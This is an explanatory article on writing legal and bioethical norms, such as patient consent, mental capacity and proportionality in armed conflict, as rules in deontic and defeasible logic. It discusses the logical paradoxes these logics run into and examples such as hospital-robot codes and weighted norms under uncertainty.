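# Encoding legal and bioethical norms as formal logic for automated decisions

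## What it means to write a norm as a logical rule

A norm is a statement of what people must, may or must not do. Norms come from law, professional codes and ethical theories, and nearly all exist only as prose. To encode a norm is to rewrite it in a formal language so that a computer program can derive what it requires from the facts of a case. The field of artificial intelligence and law works with statutes, regulations and contracts, while machine ethics works with moral theory. Many researchers in both fields use deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Encoding norms is demanding in bioethics, which covers medical treatment and research, and in international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, because a wrong conclusion in either can kill someone.

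### Two norms and their predicates

One norm that looks easy to encode is that treatment needs the consent of a competent patient. The Council of Europe put the general rule into Article 5 of the Oviedo Convention, its treaty on human rights and biomedicine: nobody may carry out an intervention in the health field until the person concerned has given "free and informed consent". The person must first receive appropriate information about the purpose, nature, consequences and risks of the intervention, and may withdraw consent at any time. For a patient x and a treatment t, the norm becomes:

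```
IF    competent(x, t)
AND   NOT valid_consent(x, t)
THEN  FORBIDDEN: treat x with t

valid_consent(x, t)  IF   informed(x, t)
                     AND  agreed_freely(x, t)
                     AND  NOT withdrawn(x, t)
```

The lower-case terms with brackets are predicates, conditions that are true or false of a case. FORBIDDEN is the deontic part, the conclusion about what the doctor may do.

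A norm that looks hard is the ban on attacks that cause excessive civilian harm. It stands in Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. For an attack a, with expected incidental harm h (civilian deaths, injuries, damage to civilian objects, or a combination) and anticipated military advantage m:

```
IF    expected_incidental_harm(a, h)
AND   anticipated_concrete_and_direct_advantage(a, m)
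AND   excessive(h, m)
THEN  FORBIDDEN: launch a
```

The two rules have much the same logical form, and a programmer could enter either in a few minutes. They differ in what determines whether their predicates apply.

Behind "competent" there is a good deal. Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the statute for England and Wales, a person is unable to make a decision if he or she cannot do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate the decision. This is a constitutive rule, a rule about what counts as something in law. The ban on treating without consent is a regulative rule, a rule about what people must or must not do. Constitutive rules supply the predicates that regulative rules need:

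```
unable_to_decide(x, t)  IF  NOT can_understand(x, t)
                        OR  NOT can_retain(x, t)
                        OR  NOT can_use_or_weigh(x, t)
                        OR  NOT can_communicate(x, t)
```

English law also determines what the encoder should enter when evidence is thin. Cardiff University's guide to the Act explains that people count as able to make their own decisions until someone shows otherwise. The statutory text reproduced by the Legal Action Group sets the standard of proof at the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. Even after the rule is broken down, some inputs still require judgment. A person who can follow an explanation suited to their circumstances, such as one in simple language, does not count as unable to understand. The value of `can_understand` therefore depends partly on how well the doctor explained, and somebody has to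 judge whether the explanation was suitable.

Additional Protocol I has constitutive rules too. Article 50(1) defines a civilian as anyone outside certain listed categories of fighters, and adds that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52(2) sets two conditions for an object to be a military objective. But the Protocol doesn't define "excessive" the way section 3 defines "unable to make a decision". Diakonia's *The principle of proportionality* describes proportionality as one of the hardest rules of IHL to apply, because it balances two factors that have little to do with each other. Suppose a commander expects an attack on a fuel depot to kill three civilians and delay an enemy advance by two days. A program can store both numbers, but the treaty gives no rule for computing from them whether "excessive" is true or false.

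### Structure, application, authority

People debating encoding tend to conflate three questions. The structure question is whether logic can express the form of the norm, that is, its conditions, exceptions and consequence. The application question is whether a person or machine can reliably tell if the predicates hold in a real case. The authority question is whether the program's conclusion may stand as a decision. Answering yes to one does not settle the others, and a good part of the disagreement in this field seems to be between people answering different questions.

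Dennis and Perea del Olmo, in *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*, encoded the case of Mrs A., an 88-year-old woman whose haemoglobin had dropped from 12 to 4 in six months. Her anaemia might have come from stomach bleeding, which would kill her without treatment, and the first step was a gastroscopy. She refused any further examination or treatment. The encoding has twelve labelled if-then rules and a list of priorities that decide which rule prevails in a conflict. One chain of rules goes from low haemoglobin to anaemia, then to bleeding, then to death, and finally to duties to treat her, examine her and obtain her consent. A refusal cancels those duties. However, anaemia also leads to the conclusion that she is not in her right mind, which cancels the refusal and creates a duty to consult her next of kin. A living will, which records an earlier decision about treatment,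 leads back to the conclusion that she is in her right mind.

Dennis and Perea del Olmo ran three versions. With no information about consent, the program output that the doctor ought to obtain consent, examine, treat and consult the next of kin. Adding a refusal did not change the output. With both a refusal and a living will, the program produced no recommendations.

The encoding's structure mostly works but has two faults. The first, which the researchers report themselves, is that "obtain consent" and "examine" appear side by side, although consent has to come first and the duty to examine depends on the answer. The second is that they wrote the rule about refusal as a "defeater", a rule that can cancel a conclusion but never establish one. As a result, the third version reaches no conclusion where Article 5 of the Oviedo Convention would prohibit treatment. Both faults look repairable.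 An encoder could add time points to the predicates, though this would make the rules harder to read, and could replace the defeater with a rule that concludes "do not treat".

The rules handle the application question less well. Dennis and Perea del Olmo note that low haemoglobin can affect decision-making, but their rule infers incapacity from anaemia in every patient who has no living will. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a doctor would have to presume that Mrs A. has the four abilities, ask about each of them, and not set her refusal aside on a blood count alone. The rule about living wills makes the opposite error. A document she signed years ago is evidence of what she wanted then, but only weak evidence of her state of mind today. The third version of the program rightly drops the duty to treat, but relies on a doubtful premise to do so.

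Authority hardly comes up with Mrs A., since the program only recommends, but it is central in IHL. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, drew on a workshop of 27 legal experts about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, identify and select targets and apply force without human intervention. Participants gave four reasons why the law permits only limited reliance on such systems. The first is that some rules require judgements in context that nobody can translate into technical indicators. The other three would hold even for a machine that applied every predicate perfectly: some rules expressly bind human beings, such as "those who plan or decide upon an attack" in Article 57; a machine cannot be held accountable for a violation; and unlimited reliance would go against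 the Martens Clause, which invokes the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

Not every state accepts this. The United States and the United Kingdom read the same rules as allowing a high degree of reliance on autonomous functions, provided that decisions reflect human agency and humans stay accountable. Bruun and colleagues also found disagreement over whether the present limits are technical or legal. The difference matters in practice because better technology could remove a technical limit but not a legal one.

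### Rules, standards and principles

Norms differ in how much they leave to be decided in each case. A rule, in the lawyer's sense, attaches a fixed consequence to facts that people can establish without much evaluation. One norm that comes close is that a person who cannot communicate a decision by any means counts as unable to make it. A standard names a criterion, such as "excessive", "feasible" or "appropriate information", and leaves the evaluation to whoever applies it. A principle, such as respect for autonomy, is a reason in favour of a result, and it can be outweighed by another principle in one case and still be valid.

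The word "rule" is ambiguous here because lawyers distinguish rules from standards, while in logic every if-then statement is a rule. An encoder can write a standard such as proportionality as an if-then statement, but one of its predicates then contains the evaluation. Rules in the lawyer's sense also raise difficulties because most ordinary terms have open texture, meaning that nobody has settled in advance how they apply to unforeseen cases.

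Lawyers can narrow a standard without turning it into a rule, as they have with proportionality. According to CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre that publishes a legal toolkit, proportionality is assessed before the attack, in good faith, from the position of a reasonable military commander with the information reasonably available at the time. This determines whose estimates of h and m go into the encoding, and as of when, but leaves `excessive` as open as before. The duty to take precautions is also open-ended. In CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, the care that the law requires rises with the risk to civilians, so no single checklist can satisfy the duty in every operation.

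Bioethics relies heavily on principles, most commonly the four set out by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Respect for autonomy means leaving people free to make their own choices and giving them the information to do so. Beneficence means preventing harm and doing good, non-maleficence means not inflicting harm, and justice concerns the fair distribution of benefits and burdens. All four are prima facie duties. *Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions*, a guide for assessing health technologies, explains that a person must fulfil such a duty unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger one.

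The framework does not rank its four principles. Braus (2024) recounts in *Compassionate Principlism* that some early readers put autonomy first, that others objected to this as an Anglo-American bias, and that most supporters now treat the four as equals. Instead of a ranking, Beauchamp and Childress offer two procedures, specification and balancing. Specification makes a principle more definite. Their example is to respect the autonomy of competent patients by following their advance directives once they become incompetent. That norm would have served Mrs A. better than the program's living-will rule, since it honours her earlier decision without treating her as competent now. Balancing is reasoning about which norm should prevail when several conflict. Critics such as Clouser and Gert reply that the framework gives no unified guide to action because no moral theory ties the principles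 together. A program that has to resolve conflicts needs priorities or weights, which the four principles do not include.

IHL comes in numbered articles, which helps. Three duties matter most for decisions about attacks.

| Duty | Additional Protocol I | Content | Terms that need evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Arts 48, 51(2)–(3), 52 | Direct attacks only at combatants, civilians directly participating in hostilities, and military objectives | "direct part in hostilities", "effective contribution to military action", "definite military advantage" |
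| Precautions in attack | Art. 57 | Take constant care to spare civilians; verify targets; choose means and methods that minimise incidental harm; cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful; warn civilians where circumstances permit | "everything feasible", "effective advance warning" |
| Proportionality in attack | Art. 51(5)(b), repeated in Art. 57(2) | Do not launch an attack whose expected incidental harm would be excessive against the anticipated military advantage | "excessive", "concrete and direct" |

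These duties also bind states that have not joined the Protocol, because customary law contains parallel rules. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, conclude from state practice that the proportionality rule applies in both international and non-international armed conflicts.

### Deciding, blocking and advising

How much authority a machine has depends on how the encoding is used. In an automated decision, the machine's conclusion takes effect without a person judging the individual case. The machine may instead only block options that the rules forbid, leaving people to choose among the rest, or it may only advise. With the consent rule, for example, hospital software could cancel an operation outright, refuse to schedule one until staff have recorded consent, or show the surgeon a warning.

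Mrs A.'s program is an adviser. Most, if not all, participants at the workshop that Bruun and colleagues describe thought it might be technically possible to encode "doubt" about civilian status. They wanted such code only as a fail-safe, not to replace human evaluation, so it would be a blocker. Some states and experts also see no legal obstacle to using algorithms as advisers that help decision-makers find gaps in their information about a target.

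Blocking an attack is often the cautious choice, since an attack that does not happen causes no incidental harm. In medicine, blocking can itself cause harm, because a program that wrongly blocks a gastroscopy may leave a patient to bleed to death. Blocking also protects only against what the encoder thought of, so an option that passes may still be unlawful if the encoder left out the rule that forbids it. A program that only gives advice is in practice close to one that decides when nobody has the time or the standing to contradict it.

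### The case for encoding and the case against

Supporters of encoding argue that it makes decisions more consistent, easier to explain and easier to check. A program given the same facts twice reaches the same conclusion, which tired clinicians and officers do not always do. A program can also show how it reached a conclusion, as Dennis and Perea del Olmo's does by returning each conclusion with the facts and rules that produced it. They add that keeping exceptions apart from general rules makes an encoding easier for the people affected to understand, and lets encoders add an exception without rewriting the old rules. Anyone can read the written rule that infers incapacity from anaemia and object to it, but no one can correct the same inference if a doctor makes it silently. In the military debate, some states and experts hold that autonomous functions could improve compliance with IHL.

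Opponents point to exceptions, context and judgment. Even the consent norm has exceptions whose limits are uncertain. The European Court of Human Rights received a request for an advisory opinion on what protective conditions states must set for treating a mental disorder without consent, and on treatment meant to protect other people, which the relevant article of the Oviedo Convention does not cover. Context matters because the same act can be lawful in one situation and unlawful in another for reasons that no encoder foresaw. Judgment is also hard to encode, and several of the workshop participants observed that technical indicators for a term like "excessive" require users to quantify how much they value different factors before the case arises. Dennis and Perea del Olmo concede that their own method gives ethical results only if the rules and priorities are correct, and a program cannot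 check that for itself.

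## Choosing a logic for obligations and permissions

The consent rule ended in the word FORBIDDEN, and an encoder has to decide what a program may infer from that word. Classical logic has no operator for prohibition or duty. An encoder could write a duty as a plain implication, such as "if a doctor learns something in confidence, she keeps it to herself", but this produces a contradiction when a doctor breaks the duty. The program then holds the implication, the fact that she learned something in confidence and the fact that she told someone. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a single breach would let the program derive anything.

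A doctor who breaks a confidence does wrong only because she had a duty to keep it, and breaking it did not end that duty. A logic of norms therefore has to allow "she ought to keep the confidence" to be true when "she keeps the confidence" is false.

### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic (SDL) adds one operator, O, to propositional logic. The formula Op means "it ought to be that p". With ¬ for "not", prohibition is O¬p and permission, Pp, is ¬O¬p. Permission is thus the dual of obligation, so a doctor may tell a colleague something exactly when she has no obligation not to. If a legal or ethical code doesn't address this, an encoder can derive neither the permission nor the prohibition from it in SDL, and a program needs a further convention to treat the omission as permission.

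Two axioms govern the operator (→ means "if ... then"):

```
K    O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
D    Op → ¬O¬p
```

In standard deontic logic (SDL), axiom K means that if it ought to be the case that p implies q, and p ought to be the case, then q ought to be the case. Axiom D excludes conflicting obligations. SDL also has a rule that every theorem, meaning any statement provable by logic alone, ought to be the case. A statement that something happened is not a theorem, so a program cannot use this rule to infer that it ought to have happened.

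Logicians explain O using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. A world is ideal if everyone in it meets every norm. Op is true when p holds in all ideal worlds, and Pp is true when p holds in at least one. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2014) explains that, on this reading, axiom D amounts to the assumption that there is always an ideal world. The actual world need not be ideal, so a duty can still hold when someone violates it.

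### A broken confidence

SDL runs into trouble when a norm tells people what to do after a violation. Roderick Chisholm published the problem in 1963. His example was about helping one's neighbours, but the same structure appears in a hospital code on confidentiality:

1. The doctor ought to keep the patient's confidence.
2. It ought to be that, if she keeps it, she sends no breach notice.
3. If she does not keep it, she ought to send a breach notice.
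4. She does not keep it.

Sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies because someone has broken another obligation. The four sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Let k stand for "she keeps the confidence" and n for "she sends a notice":

```
1.  O k
2.  O(k → ¬n)
3.  ¬k → O n
4.  ¬k
5.  O k → O ¬n      from 2, by K
6.  O ¬n            from 1 and 5
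7.  O n             from 3 and 4
8.  ¬O ¬n           from 7, by D
```

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other. In every ideal world, the doctor would both send a notice and not send one, so there would be no ideal world, contrary to D. Steen and Fuenmayor (2022), in *Bridging between LegalRuleML and TPTP for Automated Normative Reasoning*, point out that a program can derive any obligation, including one to kill the neighbours, from Chisholm's sentences encoded this way. They call the name "standard deontic logic" a misnomer because the system has many undesirable properties and well-known paradoxes, and they note that people who work on normative reasoning now usually choose other logics.

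Putting the "if" inside the operator in line 3, as in line 2, turns the third sentence into O(¬k → n) and removes the contradiction. But O(¬k → n) already follows from O k, and so does O(¬k → q) for any q. This is Prior's paradox, in which doing something forbidden commits a person to everything. The formula is also useless after the breach, because a program can't derive O n from it and ¬k.

Suppose instead that both "if ... then"s go outside the obligation operator, so that the second sentence becomes k → O¬n. Furbach and colleagues prefer this form, and it does yield the duty to send a notice. But an "if ... then" of this kind is true whenever its condition is false, so the second sentence follows from the fact that the doctor talked. Furbach and colleagues tested a version of the paradox about theft and punishment with a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs. They confirmed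 that the mixed encoding is inconsistent and that each uniform one contains a redundant sentence.

The outside form has a more concrete defect than redundancy. O k and O n together imply that the doctor ought both to keep the confidence and to send a notice that she has broken it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* discusses this result, usually called the "pragmatic oddity", through a parallel case about a broken promise and an apology. It also explains why deleting axiom D does not help. The conflicting duties O n and O¬n remain, and as long as the logic keeps K and the rule about theorems, a single conflict makes everything both obligatory and forbidden.

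### Whether norms can be premises at all

Ross's paradox arises in standard deontic logic (SDL) because Op implies O(p or q), so someone who ought to post a letter ought to post it or burn it. Likewise, a doctor who ought to keep a confidence ought to keep it or sell the record, and she satisfies the second obligation by selling the record. Hansen recounts in *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic* that some logicians find this no stranger than the fact that "p or q" follows from p.

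Alf Ross devised the example in 1941 while arguing about whether commands can figure in logical inferences at all. In a valid inference, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. On a common view, norms and commands are neither true nor false, so it seems that they cannot be premises. Yet everyone reasons from "keep all confidences" and "this is a confidence" to "keep this". This problem is called Jørgensen's dilemma. Jørgen Jørgensen proposed getting around it by describing the state of affairs in which people obey the command, drawing conclusions from that description, and turning the conclusions back into commands. Ross applied this method to "Post the letter!" and derived "Post the letter or burn it!"

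The usual reply is that O k is a statement that a norm exists, not a norm itself, so it can be true or false. For example, "Under this hospital's code, doctors must keep confidences" is true if the code contains that duty. This seems sufficient for encoding, since a program that applies a code only reasons about the norms in force and doesn't issue them.

However, the reply makes SDL's axioms harder to defend. People make the norms that are in force, and they make mistakes. If one regulation requires disclosure of an infection and another prohibits it, both statements about what is in force are true, but axiom D rules this out. In SDL, a duty to keep confidences also implies a duty to keep confidences or sell records, which nobody enacted. Hansen describes a reading that makes this second problem harmless, in which Op means that p is necessary for satisfying everything the authority demands.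 Keeping confidences or selling records is necessary for that, but not sufficient. Compliance software should therefore check conduct against the norms that the encoder entered and ignore the obligations that merely follow from them. The problem of the broken confidence remains, because SDL lacks a proper way to write "if".

### Repairs and what they cost

Prior's paradox led Georg Henrik von Wright, who had founded modern deontic logic in 1951, to introduce a two-place operator in 1956. In this dyadic logic, O(a|b) means "a ought to be, given b", where "given" is not an ordinary "if ... then". A common interpretation ranks worlds from better to worse and counts O(a|b) as true when a holds in the best of the worlds where b holds. For the confidentiality case, an encoder would rank "keeps it, no notice" first, "breaks it, notice" second and "breaks it, no notice" below that. Then O(k), O(¬n|k)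 and O(n|¬k) are all true, and adding ¬k produces no contradiction.

The logic describes the code correctly but yields no instruction when the doctor asks what to do now. The program contains the conditional obligation O(n|¬k) and the fact ¬k, but it cannot detach the unconditional obligation O n in the ranking semantics, because the doctor sends no notice in the best worlds overall.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones restored the missing step in 2002 by distinguishing two derived obligations. When the breach is a fixed fact but the doctor can still either send the notice or not, their system yields an actual obligation to send it and an ideal obligation to keep the confidence and send nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which obligation should guide action. The second objection looks manageable in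 software, because a designer can show the doctor the actual obligation and record the ideal one in a log of violations. A more awkward feature is that what counts as fixed depends partly on people's decisions. A doctor who has firmly decided to talk would then have only an ideal duty to keep quiet, unless the encoder enters a breach as fixed only after it has happened.

*Automated Reasoning in Normative Detachment Structures with Ideal Conditions* (Libal and Pascucci, 2018) keeps the distinction between ideal and actual duties but uses a much simpler logic that a theorem prover can handle. Its example comes from the Porto bus company. Ideally, passengers have a ticket ready before boarding. If they have one, they ought to validate it; if they don't, they ought to buy one at once; and if they ought to buy one, they ought to pay the exact fare. For a passenger without a ticket, the logic yields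 actual duties to buy one and to pay the exact fare, but no actual duty to have had a ticket ready. That result suits the bus example, but in the confidentiality case, after the first leak, the logic would drop the actual duty to keep the confidence, even though a doctor who has told one person still must not tell a second. To avoid this, the encoder would have to split k into a separate duty of confidence for each possible listener.

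Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, treats a norm as a pair consisting of a condition and a content, rather than as a statement that is true or false. The program takes the facts as input, finds the pairs whose conditions are met, and outputs their contents. Jørgensen's dilemma doesn't arise, since no norm is a premise. The confidentiality code becomes three pairs: (always, k), (k, ¬n) and (¬k, n). Given the input ¬k, the simplest version outputs k and n, which is the pragmatic oddity again. Constrained versions set aside any norm whose content conflicts with the facts, which leaves only n. That is the right instruction, but the output no longer includes k, the duty that the doctor broke, so the hospital must record the breach by other means.

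*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) adds that input/output logics cannot express norms about norms. This matters in bioethics, where a regulation may require an ethics committee to prohibit certain trials.

Logics of agency make explicit who holds each obligation. An SDL formula can express that the confidence ought to stay secret, but it doesn't specify who must keep it secret. John Horty's logic has one operator for "agent α sees to it that p" and another for "α ought to see to it that p". With these, an encoder can give the doctor the duty of confidence, the hospital a duty to stop a receptionist from leaking the file, and the records office the duty to send notices. These operators don't by themselves remove Chisholm's contradiction, though. If the doctor's personal "ought" obeys K and D, the eight-line derivation still goes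 through.

Defeasible deontic logic, in which a stronger rule can defeat a weaker one, is a further option and belongs with the treatment of exceptions.

### The hospital robots

*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006), by Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, is the best-known attempt to apply a logic of agency in medicine. They propose that a robot should act only if a program can prove the act permissible in a deontic logic that humans have selected. They argue that testing can't establish trust, because a machine may pass every trial so far and still fail the next one, whereas a proof covers all cases.

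In their example, two robots look after two patients in intensive care. Robot R1 could end the first patient's life support to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists. Robot R2 could delay the second patient's expensive pain medication to save money. The researchers rank the four possible outcomes: doing neither is best, delaying the medication is bad, ending life support is worse, and doing both is worst. They then compare four ethical codes, J, J\*, O and O\* (here O is the name of a code, not the operator).

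| Code | Duty of R1 | Duty of R2 | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | End life support | None | No |
| J\* | End life support | Delay medication | No |
| O | None | Do not delay medication | No |
| O\* | Do not end life support | Do not delay medication | Yes |

O\* includes O, so R2 ought not to delay the medication, and O\* adds that R1 ought not to end life support. The proof for O\* assumes that both robots do as they ought. Neither act then occurs, which is the best outcome by definition. The proof fails under O because R1 has no relevant duty, so nothing rules out that it ends life support.

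The proof depends mainly on the assumption that the robots do as they ought. Bringsjord and colleagues state it for "stringent" obligations: if a robot is obliged to see to it that it is obliged to do something, it does that thing. The codes impose only ordinary obligations, and the researchers leave human overseers, working with reasoning software, to determine whether these are stringent. So the proof does not establish that any robot will comply.

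Furbach and colleagues later proved a weaker version of the result in plain SDL, without this assumption. They showed that under O\* the best outcome holds in every ideal world, but not that it holds in the actual hospital.

The proof also doesn't show that O\* is the right code. The researchers supplied the ranking, and someone who ranked outcomes by the number of survivors would put the death of one patient and the rescue of five at the top. The proof doesn't settle how to apply the code either, for instance how late a dose must be before it counts as delayed. A proof covers every case that fits its premises, but finding out whether a real ward fits them takes the kind of observation and testing that the method was supposed to replace.

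Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their method. It requires that humans can state the code in clear English. If the software reaches no verdict, the robot stops and waits for people to decide, which may itself do harm in intensive care. The method also doesn't cover situations where someone has already violated a duty. They derive Chisholm's contradiction from a case about a surgeon who fails to perform a life-saving operation, and leave contrary-to-duty reasoning to future work.

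### Expressiveness and computing cost

A richer language lets an encoder stay closer to the text of a norm, but it makes conclusions harder to compute. First-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists", is undecidable in general, which means no program can always determine whether a conclusion follows from a set of formulas. A suitable program will eventually find a proof if one exists, but it may run forever if none does. This is a serious defect in software that clinicians must use to check whether a treatment is permissible.

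Furbach and colleagues translate standard deontic logic into a description logic, a restricted language with unary and binary predicates, for which their prover always reaches an answer. A program can run if-then rules even faster, in time roughly proportional to their length, if the rules have no variables and each has a single condition as its conclusion. But without variables, an encoder has to write out the consent rule separately for every patient and every treatment.

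Bringsjord and colleagues accepted the heavier computation. The multi-agent logic behind their hospital example is decidable, but they expected real applications to need mixtures of logics. These would be translated into first-order logic because its provers are so well developed. They estimated that a code and the facts of its domain would need no more than four million formulas, which they thought provers of the time could already handle fast enough. Some short norms need a more expressive logic than theirs. They noted that even Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being requires "for all" to range over states of affairs as well as over robots and people.

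Steen and Fuenmayor let the encoder write norms in a neutral format and choose the logic afterwards, because no deontic logic has become the standard and building a good prover for each would take too much work. Software then translates the norms into higher-order logic, for which general provers exist. Steen and Fuenmayor demonstrate this with three logics. Higher-order logic is so expressive that a prover is not guaranteed to find an answer, but a hospital could test its confidentiality rules under several logics and see which produce absurd duties before relying on any.

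### Acting on uncertain beliefs

All of these logics assume that the facts and norms are given, but a doctor or a machine often has neither. Engesser and Ciabattoni severely restrict the language, which lets them add beliefs. In their logic, obligations and prohibitions apply only to simple contents. The logic therefore cannot express an obligation to "keep the confidence or sell the record", so Ross's paradox does not arise. Conflicting duties do not cause a contradiction. When the formulas contain no beliefs, checking whether a set of them is consistent is NP-complete, meaning that a program can verify a proposed solution quickly but all known methods of finding one are slow in the worst case.

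Each norm carries a weight, and the agent chooses the act with the lowest total weight of violations. If its beliefs leave several situations open, it judges each act by the highest total that act could incur. In one example, an autonomous car has an ambulance behind it. The duty to move right for the ambulance has weight 1, and the ban on moving right when a cyclist is there has weight 2. The car can't tell whether there is a cyclist, so it stays put, because that violates only the duty of weight 1, while moving right could violate the ban of weight 2. If the road was in fact clear, moving right would have violated neither norm.

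Weighting violations also handles the case of the broken confidence. Once the doctor has talked, she has one violation if she sends the notice and two if she doesn't. Sending it is therefore better with any positive weights, and the original breach still counts against her. Most repairs designed for this problem handle it less neatly.

However, judging by the worst case can make the recommendation depend on a norm that the doctor's decision can no longer affect. Suppose she has misaddressed a letter and does not know whether anyone read it. Failing to send a due notice has weight 1, and sending a needless one has weight 2. The worst-case total is 2 if she sends a notice and 1 if she does not, so the recommendation is not to send one. Suppose the encoder then adds the duty of confidence, with weight 5. If someone read the letter, she has violated that duty whatever she does next, so the worst-case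 total becomes 5 if she sends a notice and 6 if she does not, and the recommendation changes to sending one. An encoder can avoid this by counting only norms that the present decision affects. The method also does not use probabilities, so a remote chance that someone read the letter counts as much as a likely one.

Engesser and Ciabattoni show that uncertainty does no harm if the norms refer to the agent's own beliefs and those beliefs are correct. The car's duties become "move right if you believe an ambulance is coming and can rule out a cyclist" and "do not move right if you cannot rule one out". These duties never conflict, and the choice that is best according to the car's beliefs is in fact the best one. But this solution changes the norms. A law that requires drivers to give way to ambulances differs from one that requires it only of drivers who have ruled out cyclists, and an encoder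 has no authority to substitute one for the other.

Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that, for norms in this belief-based form, a program can quickly convert the choice into a problem for MaxSAT solvers, which look for a solution whose violated constraints carry the lowest total penalty. The conversion works only if the agent believes, for each norm, either that it is in force or that it is not. The language can express doubt about this, such as a doctor's doubt whether a new disclosure rule has taken effect, but the conversion does not cover such cases. Engesser and Ciabattoni have yet to implement the conversion or test how it performs on large sets of norms.

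## Representing exceptions and conflicts between norms

A norm still applies to someone who violates it, whereas someone covered by an exception has not violated it. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) illustrates the difference with a rule against having a fence around one's house. Dog owners are obliged to put up a fence, and this obligation overrides the prohibition, so they do nothing wrong by having one. Someone without a dog who puts up a fence breaks the rule and is then obliged to have a white one. The repairs to Chisholm's paradox handle obligations that arise from a violation, such as the white fence, but exceptions like the dog owner's need different formal methods.

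### Why a new fact can withdraw a conclusion

Suppose a hospital's code contains three norms, much simpler than the real law. Doctors must not treat a patient without consent. In an emergency, they may treat a patient who cannot consent. They must not treat anyone against a valid advance refusal, a document in which the patient, while competent, refused the treatment in case she later became unable to decide.

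A woman needs a blood transfusion after a road accident. Her doctor knows only that she has not consented, so he concludes that he must not give it. He then learns that she is unconscious and bleeding to death, and concludes that he may. When a nurse finds a signed refusal in the woman's handbag, the doctor concludes again that he must not.

Classical logic cannot withdraw a conclusion when an exception applies, because it is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from some premises still follows when more are added. For example, one norm may prohibit treatment without consent while another permits it in an emergency. If the consent norm is a plain implication, the program derives the prohibition from the lack of consent and can never withdraw it. If the emergency norm is also a plain implication, the program derives a permission as well, which contradicts the prohibition.

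An encoder can avoid the contradiction by writing the exceptions into the rule's condition. The prohibition then applies when the patient has not consented and the case is not an emergency in which the patient cannot consent and has left no refusal. This may be the best solution for a short code that nobody expects to change. But the encoder has to edit the rule whenever someone adds an exception, and the rule soon stops resembling any sentence in the code. The program must also establish that the exceptions are absent before it derives the prohibition, so a doctor with an incomplete file may get no answer.

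The dyadic operator, "a ought to be, given b", looks more promising, since dyadic logic can consistently include both a general duty and a contrary duty for special circumstances. In the standard example, people ought not to eat with their fingers, but they ought to if the dish is asparagus. With a single ranking of worlds, however, nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds overall, while people do in the best worlds with asparagus. The best worlds overall therefore contain no asparagus, and the logic implies that there ought to be none. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) avoids this "fallacy of the prohibited exception" by ranking worlds twice, once by how good they are and once by how normal, so that asparagus counts as unusual rather than bad.

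### Rules that other rules can defeat

Defeasible logic takes a more direct approach and lets the encoder state which rules give way to which. A theory in this logic has five ingredients, which Maher, in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, explains with birds:

- Facts are beyond dispute, such as "Tweety is an emu".
- Strict rules work as in classical logic, such as "emus are birds".
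- Defeasible rules hold unless contrary evidence defeats them, such as "birds typically fly".
- Defeaters can block a conclusion but never establish one. That an animal is heavy is a reason to doubt that it flies, but does not show that it can't.
- Priorities state which of two conflicting rules prevails.

If a conclusion follows from facts and strict rules alone, the program accepts it at once. Otherwise it has to go through three steps:

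1. Find a strict or defeasible rule for the conclusion whose conditions it has all proved. Such a rule is applicable.
2. Check that the facts and strict rules do not establish the opposite.
3. Go through every rule for the opposite, including defeaters. For each, either show that one of its conditions is unprovable, or find an applicable rule on the conclusion's side that has priority over it.

A single attacking rule that survives the third step blocks the conclusion, so when two applicable rules conflict and neither has priority, the program accepts neither conclusion. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (Maher, Tachmazidis and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a penguin. The program concludes that the penguin does not fly if "penguins don't fly" has priority over "birds fly", but without that priority it reaches no positive conclusion about flying.

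Some details of the procedure can surprise an encoder. A conclusion can hold if each rule against it is beaten by some rule for it, even if no single rule beats them all. In Maher's example, a platypus lays eggs and has a bill, which both suggest that it is not a mammal, but it is also a monotreme and has fur, which suggest that it is. The monotreme rule beats the egg rule and the fur rule beats the bill rule, so the program concludes that the platypus is a mammal, although neither rule beats both. Strict rules can cause a more serious problem, since they don't automatically beat defeasible ones. If the program has proved the conditions of a strict rule only defeasibly, a contrary rule that is not weaker can block it. An absolute ban written as a strict rule may therefore not be absolute in practice. Circular definitions can also leave the program unable to prove either that a conclusion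 holds or that it fails.

*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) applies the method to norms by labelling each defeasible rule as producing either an obligation or a permission. Two permissions never conflict, so a code may permit both doing something and not doing it, but a permission does conflict with a contrary obligation. The paper encodes an Australian statute with one rule that prohibits engaging in credit activities and another, which has priority, that permits it for licence holders. It also distinguishes weak from strong permission. An act is weakly permitted if the program can show that no prohibition of it is provable, and strongly permitted if a rule explicitly allows it.

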